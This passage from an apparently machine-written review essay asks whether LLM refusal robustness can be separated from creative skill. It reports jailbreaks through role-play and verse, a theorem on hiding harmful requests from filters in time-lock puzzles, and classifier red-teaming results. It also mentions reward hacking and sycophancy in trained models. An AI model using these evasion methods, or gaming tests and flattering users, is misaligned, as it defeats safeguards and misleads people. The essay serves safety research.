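where *x* is the plain request. Suppose the student, reading a story, opens with "Sure" and gave that word a probability of 60%. The teacher, reading the bare request, gives it 0.6%. The difference is ln 100, or about 4.6, so training pushes the student strongly away from that opening. If both had given a word 30%, the difference would be zero and the word would add no pressure. If the student gave a word 10% and the teacher 40%, the difference would be about −1.4, and training would make the word more likely.

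Summing these differences over a reply and averaging over many of the student's replies gives the relative entropy between student and teacher, the same quantity Varshney and Varshney use to measure novelty. It is zero only when the student responds to the story exactly as the teacher responds to the plain request.

This requires the same text the model would write without the story, not just the same verdict. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the reframed request asks for a film scene in which a scammer deceives a victim. The model trained on saved refusals writes the scene, while the model trained on its own replies declines and suggests a more positive film. Declining is a success if the scene would have worked as a scam script, but it also leaves a screenwriter with honest intentions without the scene they requested.

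A different teacher might avoid the problem, because the student learns whatever the teacher does. In a separate experiment, Han and colleagues gave the teacher a relevant safety fact and told it to answer helpfully while including the warning. The student learned to raise such warnings without seeing the instruction. A developer could tell the teacher to write the scene but leave out anything usable. Han and colleagues didn't try this with fiction. In their example from the safety-fact experiment, the student still declined the request instead of answering with a warning.

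#### Safety results

For the jailbreak experiment, Han and colleagues trained on 100 harmful requests and tested on 100 others. Every reframing of a request used a role-play or an invented scenario, which makes the study unusually relevant to fiction. They first tested with a fixed set of reframed requests, then trained an attacking model separately against each defended model and gave it up to 40 tries at each of 83 requests. A request counted as answered if any try succeeded.

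| Model | Frames | Before training | Saved refusals | Own replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Fixed | 31.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Adaptive | 95% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Fixed | 37.8% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Adaptive | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Fixed | 36.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Adaptive | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Training on saved refusals and training on the model's own replies give similar results on the fixed frames. On the adaptive test, Qwen models trained on saved refusals still complied with more than a tenth of the requests, while those trained on their own replies complied with almost none. With only 83 requests, a score of zero is compatible with a true compliance rate of up to 4.4%.

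These results are good evidence for the coverage view. All three models could already refuse the plain requests, and a hundred training requests were enough to extend those refusals to new requests in new role-plays. The models are small, though, and the experiment doesn't show whether training on role-play also strengthens refusals in verse or other neglected forms.

#### Capability costs

Han and colleagues tested the same models on graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and instruction following (IFEval, which uses requirements a program can check, such as length or format).

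| Model | Test | Before training | Saved refusals | Own replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Science | 40.9% | 39.4% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 89.2% | 87.6% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Instructions | 84.3% | 45.3% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Science | 57.1% | 16.7% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 80.8% | 57.4% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Instructions | 84.1% | 76.9% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Science | 62.6% | 3.5% | 57.6% |
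| gpt-oss-20b | Mathematics | 90.6% | 6.8% | 88.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Instructions | 74.1% | 10.2% | 62.1% |

The paper's title describes the degradation as "minimal", but that is fair only in comparison with training on saved refusals, which ruined gpt-oss-20b. Some losses are large compared with the models' scores before training. Qwen3-8B lost about 19 points in science and 22 in mathematics.

The capability tests included no creative tasks. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the tests are narrow and leave out conversational quality, coding and work with long documents. Of the abilities tested, instruction following is the closest to creative work, because a creative request can include requirements such as a poem of fourteen lines. Instruction-following scores fell by 8 to 16 points in all three models.

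Of the two explanations from 2023, competing objectives could account for the drop, while mismatched generalisation alone would not predict it. But fine-tuning can also damage a model in ways unrelated to either explanation, and Qwen3-8B's losses in science and mathematics suggest that some of this happened. The study did not include a control copy trained on harmless material, which could have shown how much.

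Training a model to be consistent can also strengthen its faults. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that the methods it tested reliably suppressed reward hacking, in which a model games its tests, but amplified sycophancy, in which it agrees with the user regardless of the truth. The paper's tentative explanation is that agreeing with people is a coherent habit and so survives changes in wording, whereas hacks tend to be brittle and specific. Han and colleagues found that sycophancy instead fell, from 15.4% to 8.1% on average, but their teacher never saw the user's opinion. The outcome seems to depend heavily on whether the reference answer is free of the fault that training is meant to remove.

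### Classifiers outside the writer

Developers can also try to separate refusal and creative skill by giving them to different models. One model writes, and another reads the prompt and the reply and blocks anything harmful. According to *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), most production systems handle safety with guard models like this. Adding the guard doesn't change the writing model's weights, so any story that gets through is as good as it would have been otherwise.

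Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the best-documented example. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples built from a "constitution", a written set of rules about which content to allow and which to block. The first generation reduced the success rate of jailbreaks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4% across 10,000 synthetic attack prompts, according to NeuronFeed's *Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers Block 95% of AI Jailbreak Attempts*, a summary of Anthropic's own research. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude's consumer site, or about 19 conversations, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Outsiders whom Anthropic invited to break the system found one universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across many harmful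 questions, according to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

The first system checked the prompt and the reply separately, so it could miss replies that look innocent alone but are harmful in the context of the prompt, including some that use metaphor. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the reply together with the prompt. To save compute, the paper then added a lightweight classifier that passes only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive one. In the final system, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the activations of the model writing the reply. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a separate language model.

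They compared four systems:

| System | Added computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate readers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single reader of prompt and reply | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Testers spent roughly 1,700 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that gets more than five of eight dangerous questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. No attack on the final system got all eight answered.

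Cost fell dramatically, but refusals fell less. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and two of the cheaper-to-build alternatives in the table refused less than the final system. The safety gain over the older design is also uncertain. At the older design's rate, the 198,000 attempts on the final system would have found about 3.7 weaknesses, and if attempts are independent, they would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different models.

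A low overall refusal rate can still mean frequent refusals for writers working in a particular genre. If 1% of conversations involved crime fiction and every refusal fell on one of them, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that the system blocks 5% of crime-fiction conversations. Cunningham and colleagues' published rates cover production traffic as a whole, so they can't rule this out. Their rules also cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a story rarely needs the forbidden detail. It would be much harder for a classifier to distinguish a villain's speech from real manipulation or hateful propaganda.

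### What filters cannot guarantee

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) challenges the outside-classifier approach on theoretical grounds, arguing that no external filter can make an AI system safe if the filter is much weaker than the model it guards.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to set but slow to solve. In one such puzzle, the solver starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times, after each squaring keeping only the remainder on division by *n*, the product of two secret primes. With *r* = 2, *n* = 77 and *t* = 10, a solver who doesn't know the primes has to do ten squarings, one after another, to reach the answer, 16. The setter knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024, but only that exponent's remainder on division by (7 − 1) × (11 −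 1) = 60 matters. The remainder is 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and a large *t*, cryptographers believe that nobody without the primes can finish much faster than by doing every squaring in turn, even with many computers in parallel.

A harmful request locked in such a puzzle is readable to a model that has time to solve it and invisible to a filter that doesn't. Ball and colleagues also show how to disguise the puzzle inside an ordinary-looking prompt. Their main theorem then says, roughly, that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts there exist a model and a set of disguised harmful prompts such that

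- the model finds the hidden request and answers it, and
- no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the disguised prompts from innocent ones.

A second theorem covers filters on replies, including filters that run longer than the model. It assumes that a reply's harm becomes clear only through its effects in the world, which may take more computation to work out than either the filter or the model has available. In the later conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) conclude that effective filtering needs computing resources comparable to the model's own and access to the model's internals.

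The theorem reported in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) shows that some model exists which a fast filter can't protect. The mathematicians built the model in the proof to look for puzzles and obey what it finds. The article presents the result more broadly, as applying to every filter-based system. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) write in *Lecture 18* that the theorem doesn't show that "an arbitrary deployed LLM" can already be jailbroken, and that it doesn't rule out filters as a defence for a fixed, honestly trained model. Their lecture notes are from a class taught by Greg Gluch, who helped prove the theorem.

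Ball and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that filters should work for any model, since outsiders often can't inspect what a company has built. That is a good reason for a regulator not to rely on filters alone, but it matters less to a developer who trained the model and can examine it.

They also offer some evidence from existing systems, where 34% of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts got past Llama Guard 2 and 79% got past ShieldGemma, both small open filters. Those failures show that the filters are weak, but not that the theorem explains why, since ordinary jailbreaks contain no time-lock puzzle. Quanta Magazine also reports that a follow-up attack inspired by the theory worked against several commercial chatbots, so a gap in ability between filter and model can matter in practice.

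A story or poem hides harmful content much less well than a cryptographic puzzle does. Any competent reader can understand it, and a classifier can notice that a poem contains a synthesis route without being able to write good verse. The theorem therefore has little bearing on most fictional frames. It is more relevant where understanding the harm takes as much ability as producing the text, as it might with very subtle propaganda.

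Ball and colleagues also expect filters to be weaker than the model because a developer could use an equally capable filter in place of the untrusted model. This argument is less persuasive for creative work, since a system can be excellent at judging danger but mediocre at writing novels. A developer might also reasonably pay for a second strong model just to review what the first one writes. Marinov and Fitzgerald note that the theorem doesn't rule out an equally powerful filter, although such a filter might have its own weaknesses.

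The probe in Anthropic's newer system partly meets the demand for access to internals, and it uses almost no extra compute. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, the mistakes of the probe and the external classifier were more independent than those of two external classifiers, so combining them caught more attacks. If a model has to work out a hidden request before answering it, some trace of that request might appear in its activations even when the prompt looks innocent. But the model may not represent the request in a form that a simple probe can read. The probe also weakens the separation that the approach started with, because part of the system that checks for attacks now depends on the internals of the model that writes the answers.

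### What the position has to show

Han and colleagues show that training can make refusals far more robust to role-play, and Cunningham and colleagues show that a guard can block most attacks while refusing very little traffic. Neither study measures creative quality. To show that refusal can be separated from creative skill, a researcher would have to measure refusal robustness and writing quality on the same model, before and after the safety change, and find that refusals became more robust while the writing stayed as good.

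The creative tests would need to include dark but harmless fiction, because a model could keep its skill at nature poetry while losing the ability to write a convincing murderer. They would also need several replies to each prompt, since a model's stories can stay good but become less varied. Refusals to write harmless stories would have to count as creative failures, because a model scored only on completed stories could raise its average by refusing the difficult ones.

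Finding no significant difference wouldn't be enough to show that writing quality held up, because a small test can easily miss a real loss. Suppose readers compare pairs of stories, one from each version of the model, without knowing which is which. If they split evenly over 100 independent comparisons, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the safer version could actually be losing 60 to 40. With 400 comparisons, the margin falls to about five points. The researcher should decide in advance how large a loss would matter to writers, and run enough comparisons to rule it out.

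## The case that the answer depends on the kind of harm

A third position holds that "creativity against refusal" conflates two problems. Some requests are harmful because of what a reader could do with the answer. Others are harmful because the words themselves do harm when somebody means them, as with a threat or a slur. A method for defeating a shop's security tags is just as usable when a character in a story explains it, so the fictional setting shouldn't change whether the model refuses. The setting should matter for a threat, because a threat between characters in a novel isn't directed at a real person. If a model refuses less often in fiction, that may be a failure or good judgement, depending on what the user asked for.

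### Informational and expressive harm

Informational harm comes from knowledge or instructions that help someone do damage. Expressive harm comes from the words as an act, such as frightening or demeaning a person. A mild example of each, with and without a story:

| Kind of harm | Plain request | Request inside a story |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | A user wants a shoplifting method that works. The model declines. | A character teaches her nephew to shoplift. The model writes the lesson but leaves out any method that works. |
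| Expressive | A user wants a note to frighten a neighbour over a parking space. The model declines. | A bully in a novel leaves his neighbour the same note. The model writes it. |

In the shoplifting row, the model withholds the method both times, as the invariance rule behind consistency training requires. The model is right to break that rule in the parking row, because treating both notes alike would mean either refusing to write a fictional bully or helping to frighten a real neighbour. More training examples wouldn't solve this problem, because the rule is wrong for that row.

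The difference can be written as a sum. For a text *t* in a context *c*,

harm(*t*, *c*) = *I*(*t*) + *E*(*t*, *c*)

where *I* is the harm that the text would enable and *E* is the harm of saying it in that context. A frame is part of the context, so it can change *E* but not *I*. Training a model to ignore frames is therefore right when *E* is negligible and wrong when *E* is most of the harm.

The distinction between information and expression is less clear in practice, because people can copy text out of a story and use it. A user could send the bully's note to a real person, but this hardly matters, since anyone can write a short threat. Copying matters more when the text is hard to write and closely tailored to a real target. A fraudulent email that could fool a particular firm's accountant would still work if someone copied it out of the thriller and sent it, so it belongs with the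 shoplifting method even though it contains no instructions. Whether a passage could do the same harm outside the story is therefore a better test than whether it is information or expression.

### Published rules on fiction

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, forbids detailed, actionable steps for illicit or dangerous activities, whatever the context. For example, a model may describe methamphetamine in general terms but may not give quantities, temperatures or durations, even in answer to a historical question. Forbidden content is still forbidden when written in cipher or another language, and presumably also when a recipe is broken up into dialogue.

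The rules on expressive harm are more varied. Models may produce erotica and extreme gore in scientific, historical, news or artistic contexts, but a story doesn't automatically qualify. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a steamy story set on a train, and the approved reply keeps the tension but leaves out explicit detail. Hateful content is acceptable in critical, analytical or educational contexts that don't endorse it. Fiction isn't on that list, so a novelist who needs a bigot's speech depends on the model seeing the novel as critical. The rules forbid sexual content involving minors, "whether fictional or real". A model shouldn't insult people, but it may roast a balding professor who asks for it, so a user's request can make an insult acceptable even outside fiction.

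Another rule lets a model translate, summarise or correct the grammar of otherwise restricted material that the user supplies, on the reasoning that the user already has it and the added risk is small. The model may not fill in missing steps or correct dangerous instructions. A novelist could therefore have the model copy-edit a chapter with the recipe still in it, but not check whether the recipe works.

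Framing matters even when a user asks only for information. OpenAI wants its models to refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but to tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, although a thief could pose as a shopkeeper. It admits that this isn't ideal but says that withholding everything with a possible bad use would be impractical. In another example, a user who plans to build a spherical bomb asks for its volume. OpenAI says the model should refuse because helping would implicitly endorse the plan, though the formula is school geometry and the model should do the same calculation for a user who shows no such intent. A stated bad intention can thus be a reason to withhold harmless information, but a good excuse can't justify giving detailed instructions for serious harm.

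*E* depends on the audience as well as the frame. In December 2025 OpenAI described safeguards that make models take extra care over romantic role-play and graphic content with users under 18. CDO Magazine reported that models should avoid first-person sexual or violent role-play with these users, even when it isn't graphic, and that the limits hold when the user calls the request fictional. The concern is presumably the effect on the teenager who takes part, and calling the exchange a story doesn't remove that effect.

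OpenAI replaced the 2025 edition on 29 October 2026, announcing the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new edition starts from five values, including harm minimisation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what a model does. Firm boundaries suit dangerous instructions, while considering consequences leaves room for context. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them "philosophically and practically similar", so the distinctions in the older rules probably survive, though individual rules may have changed.

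Published rules describe how a company intends its models to behave, but the models may not follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) tests whether they do by generating prompts for each statement in a company's rules and checking the model's replies against that statement. The rules may also not cover every model a company makes. Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), its account of how Claude should behave, that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the document.

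### Safe-completions

Safe-completion training judges the model's reply rather than the user's prompt. OpenAI illustrates the case for it with two requests for the same technical figures about setting off fireworks material from a distance. The older model o3 answered the request that sounded like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. GPT-5 withheld the figures even when the request sounded innocent, but pointed the user to professional standards and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

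The training has two stages. In the first, a model reads the relevant safety policy and chooses one of three responses: a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, or a refusal that offers alternatives. Developers then fine-tune on those replies with the policy removed from the prompt, so that the model learns to apply the policy from memory. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, graders score each reply for safety *s* and helpfulness *h*, both from 0 to 1, and the model's reward is

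*r* = *h* × *s*

Invented scores for a heist scene show how this works:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid scene with a complete working method | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Vivid scene with no usable method | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Vivid scene with slightly too much detail | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Multiplying the scores gives a plainly dangerous scene nothing, however good it is, whereas subtracting a penalty lets enough creative merit outweigh the harm. But the scene with slightly too much detail still scores higher than the clean one. The model gains from adding detail whenever the detail raises helpfulness by a larger proportion than it lowers safety, so the method depends on how well the graders judge where the danger starts.

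For illicit behaviour, OpenAI puts that point at "meaningful facilitation", meaning a reply that would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. The model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not targeted or highly actionable help. If the user says they intend to hurt someone, the model should refuse the overview as well.

OpenAI tested the method in two ways. It compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many respects, and it trained a controlled pair of models that differed only in their safety training. Outside reviewers, who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy, compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

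| Models compared | Training | Replies rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | Comply or refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair | Safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| Production models | Comply or refuse (o3) | 85% | 32% |
| Production models | Safe-completion (GPT-5 Thinking) | 90% | 56% |

The gain in helpfulness is much larger than the gain in safety, and OpenAI itself describes the controlled pair as matched on safety.

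Automated grading of replies to about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts produced similar results. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by nine percentage points on ambiguous prompts and ten on malicious ones. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training improved safety on ambiguous prompts and left it about the same elsewhere, with a small loss on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than a point on a four-point scale. Some of that increase may reflect help given to legitimate users, because OpenAI's classifier tended to label ambiguous prompts as malicious. The helpfulness averages also include only replies graded safe, so each model's average covers a different set of replies.

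The newer models' unsafe replies tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies posed moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

More than half of the 9,000 prompts concerned illicit wrongdoing, so the evidence is strongest for informational harm. For expressive harm, the controlled pair showed one of its larger safety gains on malicious prompts about hate. It is still unclear whether the training teaches a model to distinguish a bigoted character in a novel from a bigoted pamphlet.

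Other developers of safety methods have moved in the same direction while keeping refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) preserves the boundary between what a model answers and what it refuses, and steers the refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

### Scoring a harmless scene

If a model can respond well to a harmful request in a story by writing a harmless scene, a test that counts every non-refusal as a failure will overstate the harm. Suppose a model receives 100 such requests, refuses 40, writes harmless scenes for 50 and gives real help with 10. The attack success rate is 60% if the test counts non-refusals, but 10% if it counts harmful content. If the model refused 95 of the same requests without the story and helped with five, the stories would appear to add 55 percentage points of failure when they added only five. If a developer then trained the model to write harmless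 scenes instead of its remaining refusals, the non-refusal score would get worse with no added harm.

The best-known study of verse, *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025), avoids the crudest form of this mistake, because a model could engage with a poem and still pass. It found that many models answered harmful requests far more often when they were written in verse than in prose. Three language models judged each reply by majority vote. The rubric counts instructions, technical details and substantive advice as unsafe, and it lists a vague comment on the poem's metaphor as an example of a safe reply.

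But the rubric also lists "affirmative or compliant engagement with a harmful request" as unsafe in its own right. A judge could apply that to a reply that accepts the task but gives nothing usable, which Xie and colleagues would count as a refusal. The published rates don't show how many unsafe labels rest on this clause alone, and that number matters a good deal.

Bisconti and colleagues checked the judges against 2,100 human labels on 600 replies, about 1% of the total. They report strong agreement but give no figure when describing the check. They also argue that their rates are probably a lower bound because their labelling was conservative, yet they note that language-model judges tend to mislabel harmless replies as harmful, which would push the rates up. The rates could therefore be too high or too low, but the labelling error would have to be very large to explain the whole difference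 between verse and prose.

OpenAI grades each reply on whether it breaks the policy for its category, so a harmless scene counts as safe. A separate grader rates how much harm an unsafe reply could do. This rating is useful for fiction, where a slightly careless detail and a full set of instructions would otherwise count the same. Stories are still hard to judge, as Nguyen and colleagues found when their judges disagreed on fictional requests.

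The two kinds of harm also call for different judges. For informational harm, a judge can ignore the plot and assess what the text enables a reader to do that they couldn't do before. For expressive harm, a judge has to see the whole exchange. A judge that sees only a villain's speech may classify it as sincere abuse, and one that gives too much weight to a character's name at the top may classify a real threat as fiction.

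### Mixed cases

The main objection is that many real requests contain both kinds of harm, and models are unreliable at weighing them. For example, a thriller writer may want a break-in that a locksmith would find believable. Some technical detail improves the scene, but slightly more could teach readers how to break in. A general rule about fiction can't determine how much detail is too much.

There are good reasons to doubt that models judge this well. o3 gave opposite verdicts on two requests for the same figures because the wording differed. Reviewers still rated about a tenth of GPT-5 Thinking's replies unsafe, on prompts that were mostly undisguised. Written guidance may not help much in difficult cases, where it's needed most. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's rules have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle such cases.

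Long works add another problem because the safe-completion graders score one prompt and one final reply. A novelist may ask for thirty scenes that each contain a harmless amount of detail but together amount to a usable method. A grader that scores each scene separately would approve them all.

A defender of this position can reply that judgement matters less where mistakes would be worst. OpenAI's 2025 rules ban any steps towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons whatever the context, so a model doesn't have to decide whether a thriller justifies them. For minor harms, such as a villain's insult or a vague account of shoplifting, misjudging the request does little damage. That leaves the hard judgements to a middle range of crimes, frauds and persuasive texts. The reply is convincing for weapons, but the middle range is large and includes the subjects of much popular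 fiction.

A model may not keep the two kinds of harm separate. To write villains well, it has to learn that a story can make a forbidden sentence acceptable, and it might apply the same lesson to forbidden instructions. Bisconti and colleagues' results give some reason for concern. Averaged over 25 models, verse raised the rate of unsafe replies from 5.4% to 39.7% for hate and from 6.8% to 45.1% for weapons capable of indiscriminate harm. If the models had separated the two kinds of harm properly, the rate for weapons would not have risen, even if the rate for hate did. However, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the rise could equally come from safety training that never covered verse. A researcher could tell these explanations apart by training a model only on fiction with menacing characters and no usable instructions, then testing whether it becomes more willing to give dangerous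 instructions inside a story.

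## Do more capable or more creative models refuse less reliably?

If current training methods make creative models easier to jailbreak, existing models with higher creativity scores should answer disguised harmful requests more often. Researchers have scored dozens of models for creativity and dozens for resistance to jailbreaks, but no published study appears to have correlated the two. Even rankings of how well models play villains don't measure whether they refuse harmful requests. The nearest evidence uses general capability, or a model's willingness to answer harmless requests, in place of creativity.

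### Capability in place of creativity

How closely creativity tracks general capability depends on the creativity test. Schapiro and colleagues found that MMLU-Pro scores, a measure of general capability, had a correlation of 0.87 with a ranking based on user votes and 0.77 with a writing test in which a language model compares replies to 32 demanding prompts. The correlation was 0.47 for short stories that must include certain characters and objects, and only 0.18 for proposing research ideas. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* found that larger models do better at creative tasks but don't give a wider range of answers. A trend in refusals by size or capability is therefore some evidence about models that write well, but very little about models that give varied answers.

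Studies disagree about whether more capable models refuse less reliably. In Bisconti and colleagues' poetry study, larger models in a family were not reliably safer, and attacks succeeded on average 62% of the time with hand-written poems and about 43% with prose requests converted into verse. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, found that more capable models were harder to jailbreak, apart from four early Llama models that were far more robust than their capability predicted. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which analyses a public competition to attack AI agents, found "minimal to no consistent correlation" between capability and robustness, though it counted any breach of an agent's rules, not only failures to refuse.

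These findings may be compatible. Panfilov and colleagues used language models as attackers, and success depended on the gap in ability between attacker and target, so a more capable target resists the same attacker better. People in a competition can change their approach when a target resists. A poem may succeed simply because safety training covered little verse.

The trend can also change direction within a single study. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found that small models with higher scores on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, refused plain harmful requests more reliably but complied more often with some disguised ones. The paper suggests that capable models are more likely to go along with the disguise because they follow instructions better. This is the competing-objectives explanation, and it gives the claim about creativity some indirect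 support, since following unusual instructions is part of creative work. But a weak model will also look robust if it misunderstands a disguised request or can't write a useful answer to it. The same study found no significant relation between capability and resistance to an attack spread over several turns.

### Willingness and refusal in 21 models

According to the shared-capacity argument, a model that is good at role-play accepts more of the frames that users propose. Nobody has measured this willingness across many models, but over-refusal, the rate at which a model refuses harmless requests, is a rough measure of the opposite trait. If more willing models also refused harmful requests less reliably, over-refusal and harmful compliance would have a clear negative correlation.

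Al Hasan and Biswas found a correlation of −0.032 between the two rates, with a *p*-value of 0.89. If the rates were unrelated, a sample of this size would show a correlation at least that far from zero 89% of the time.

They collected more than 7.1 million replies to four sets of prompts. Llama-3.3-70B labelled each reply as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer, and a second model repeated the labelling.

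The figure of −0.032 matches their results on OR-Bench, which contains 80,359 harmless prompts that sound risky and 655 harmful ones. Their published results list 22 models, and the correlation comes out at −0.032 when Llama-3.3-70B, the main judge, is left out. Some of the OR-Bench results:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 13.79% |
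| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.13% | 15.69% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 5.63% | 13.46% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.88% | 0.00% |
| Llama-2-7B | 10.38% | 0.00% |

The first three models answered the largest shares of harmless requests among the 21. Two of them also answered roughly one harmful request in seven. Qwen-2.5-32B answered none of the 655 harmful requests, though its true rate could be as high as about 0.6%. This result is more informative than the correlation because it shows that a model can answer almost every harmless request and still refuse plain harmful ones.

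The correlation depends heavily on Airavata, which did badly on both measures and refused more than three times as many harmless requests as any other model. Without it, the correlation among the other 20 models is about −0.40. The rank correlation, which limits the influence of any one extreme model, is about −0.31 for all 21. Neither figure is statistically significant, but both suggest an ordinary trade-off in which more willing models also answer more harmful requests. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore go too far in concluding that a model's refusal rate carries "essentially no information" about its vulnerability.

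The judges' disagreement over harmful compliance also matters. Their rates correlated at 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful compliance. Noise of this kind pulls a correlation towards zero. If agreement between the judges is a fair estimate of how reliable each rate is, then

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(0.990 × 0.356) ≈ true correlation × 0.59

A true correlation of −0.5 would show up as about −0.3. A human check doesn't resolve the disagreement between the judges. Al Hasan and Biswas say that one of them reviewed 50 cases where the judges disagreed and sided with one judge in 47 and the other in 41. Those numbers can't both be right if the judges gave different labels in every case.

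The audit doesn't settle the question about creativity because it includes no creativity test. It also measures how often models refuse harmful requests as written, without comparing the same request inside and outside a story. Qwen-2.5-32B might refuse all 655 requests when they are asked plainly but answer many of them when they are framed as part of a play. Willingness and reliable refusal of plain requests can therefore coexist, but refusals in a creative frame need to be measured separately.

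### What a sample of 21 can show

The usual test of whether a correlation *r* across *n* models differs from zero uses

*t* = *r* × √(*n* − 2) / √(1 − *r*²)

With 21 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.43 in size to be significant at the 5% level (|*t*| > 2.09), though a smaller one may still be real. The 95% confidence interval for Al Hasan and Biswas's correlation runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so their result is consistent with a moderate relation in either direction.

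A study of creativity and jailbreaks would face the same limits. If the true correlation were 0.3, a sample of 21 models would have only about a one-in-four chance of producing a significant result. A researcher would need about 85 models for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size.

These calculations assume that the models are independent, but models in the same family tend to behave alike, and the 21 include five from Qwen and three from Llama. Judging by their names, the models come from 14 families. Counting each family once would raise the threshold from 0.43 to 0.53.

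Each model also comes from only one training run. According to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), which prompts break a model depends more on its pretraining run than on its data. When people judged the replies, the pattern of vulnerability across 100 prompts correlated at 0.64 between models that the paper calls identical twins, and at 0.48 between models that shared only a training recipe. These correlations describe which prompts succeed, and two models could fail on different prompts at the same overall rate. But a small set of prompts might happen to match one run's weak points, and a researcher could then mistake an accident of training for a property of creative models.

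### Investment in safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, attributes most of the difference between models to the effort and resources that developers put into building, testing and deploying defences. The institute, a government body, has tested leading models since 2023 and by the time of the report had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

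It measures robustness by how long its experts need to find a jailbreak. They took 10 minutes to find a way to extract answers about biological misuse from one leading system, and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, for another released six months later. By then, several companies had introduced new safety training, added real-time monitoring and put more work into finding and fixing jailbreaks.

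In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, the institute's Xander Davies describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The developer had concentrated its defences on biology. Creative ability can't explain the difference, because the model is the same in both cases. Davies also says that some companies' latest models take about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while others take about five hours.

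In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. The estimates ranged from $58 for one model to more than $14,000 for two others.

More capable models seem only mildly more robust. Using data from the public agent competition, the institute compared robustness with scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and found an *R*² of 0.097. GPQA scores therefore account for about a tenth of the variation in robustness, a correlation of about 0.31. Davies describes the trend as positive but not dramatic. If the comparison covers the 19 models in the competition's benchmark, the confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.17 to 0.67, so the true relation could be absent or fairly strong. The institute also notes that a more capable system can be easier to attack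 when it understands a language or encoding that its monitor doesn't.

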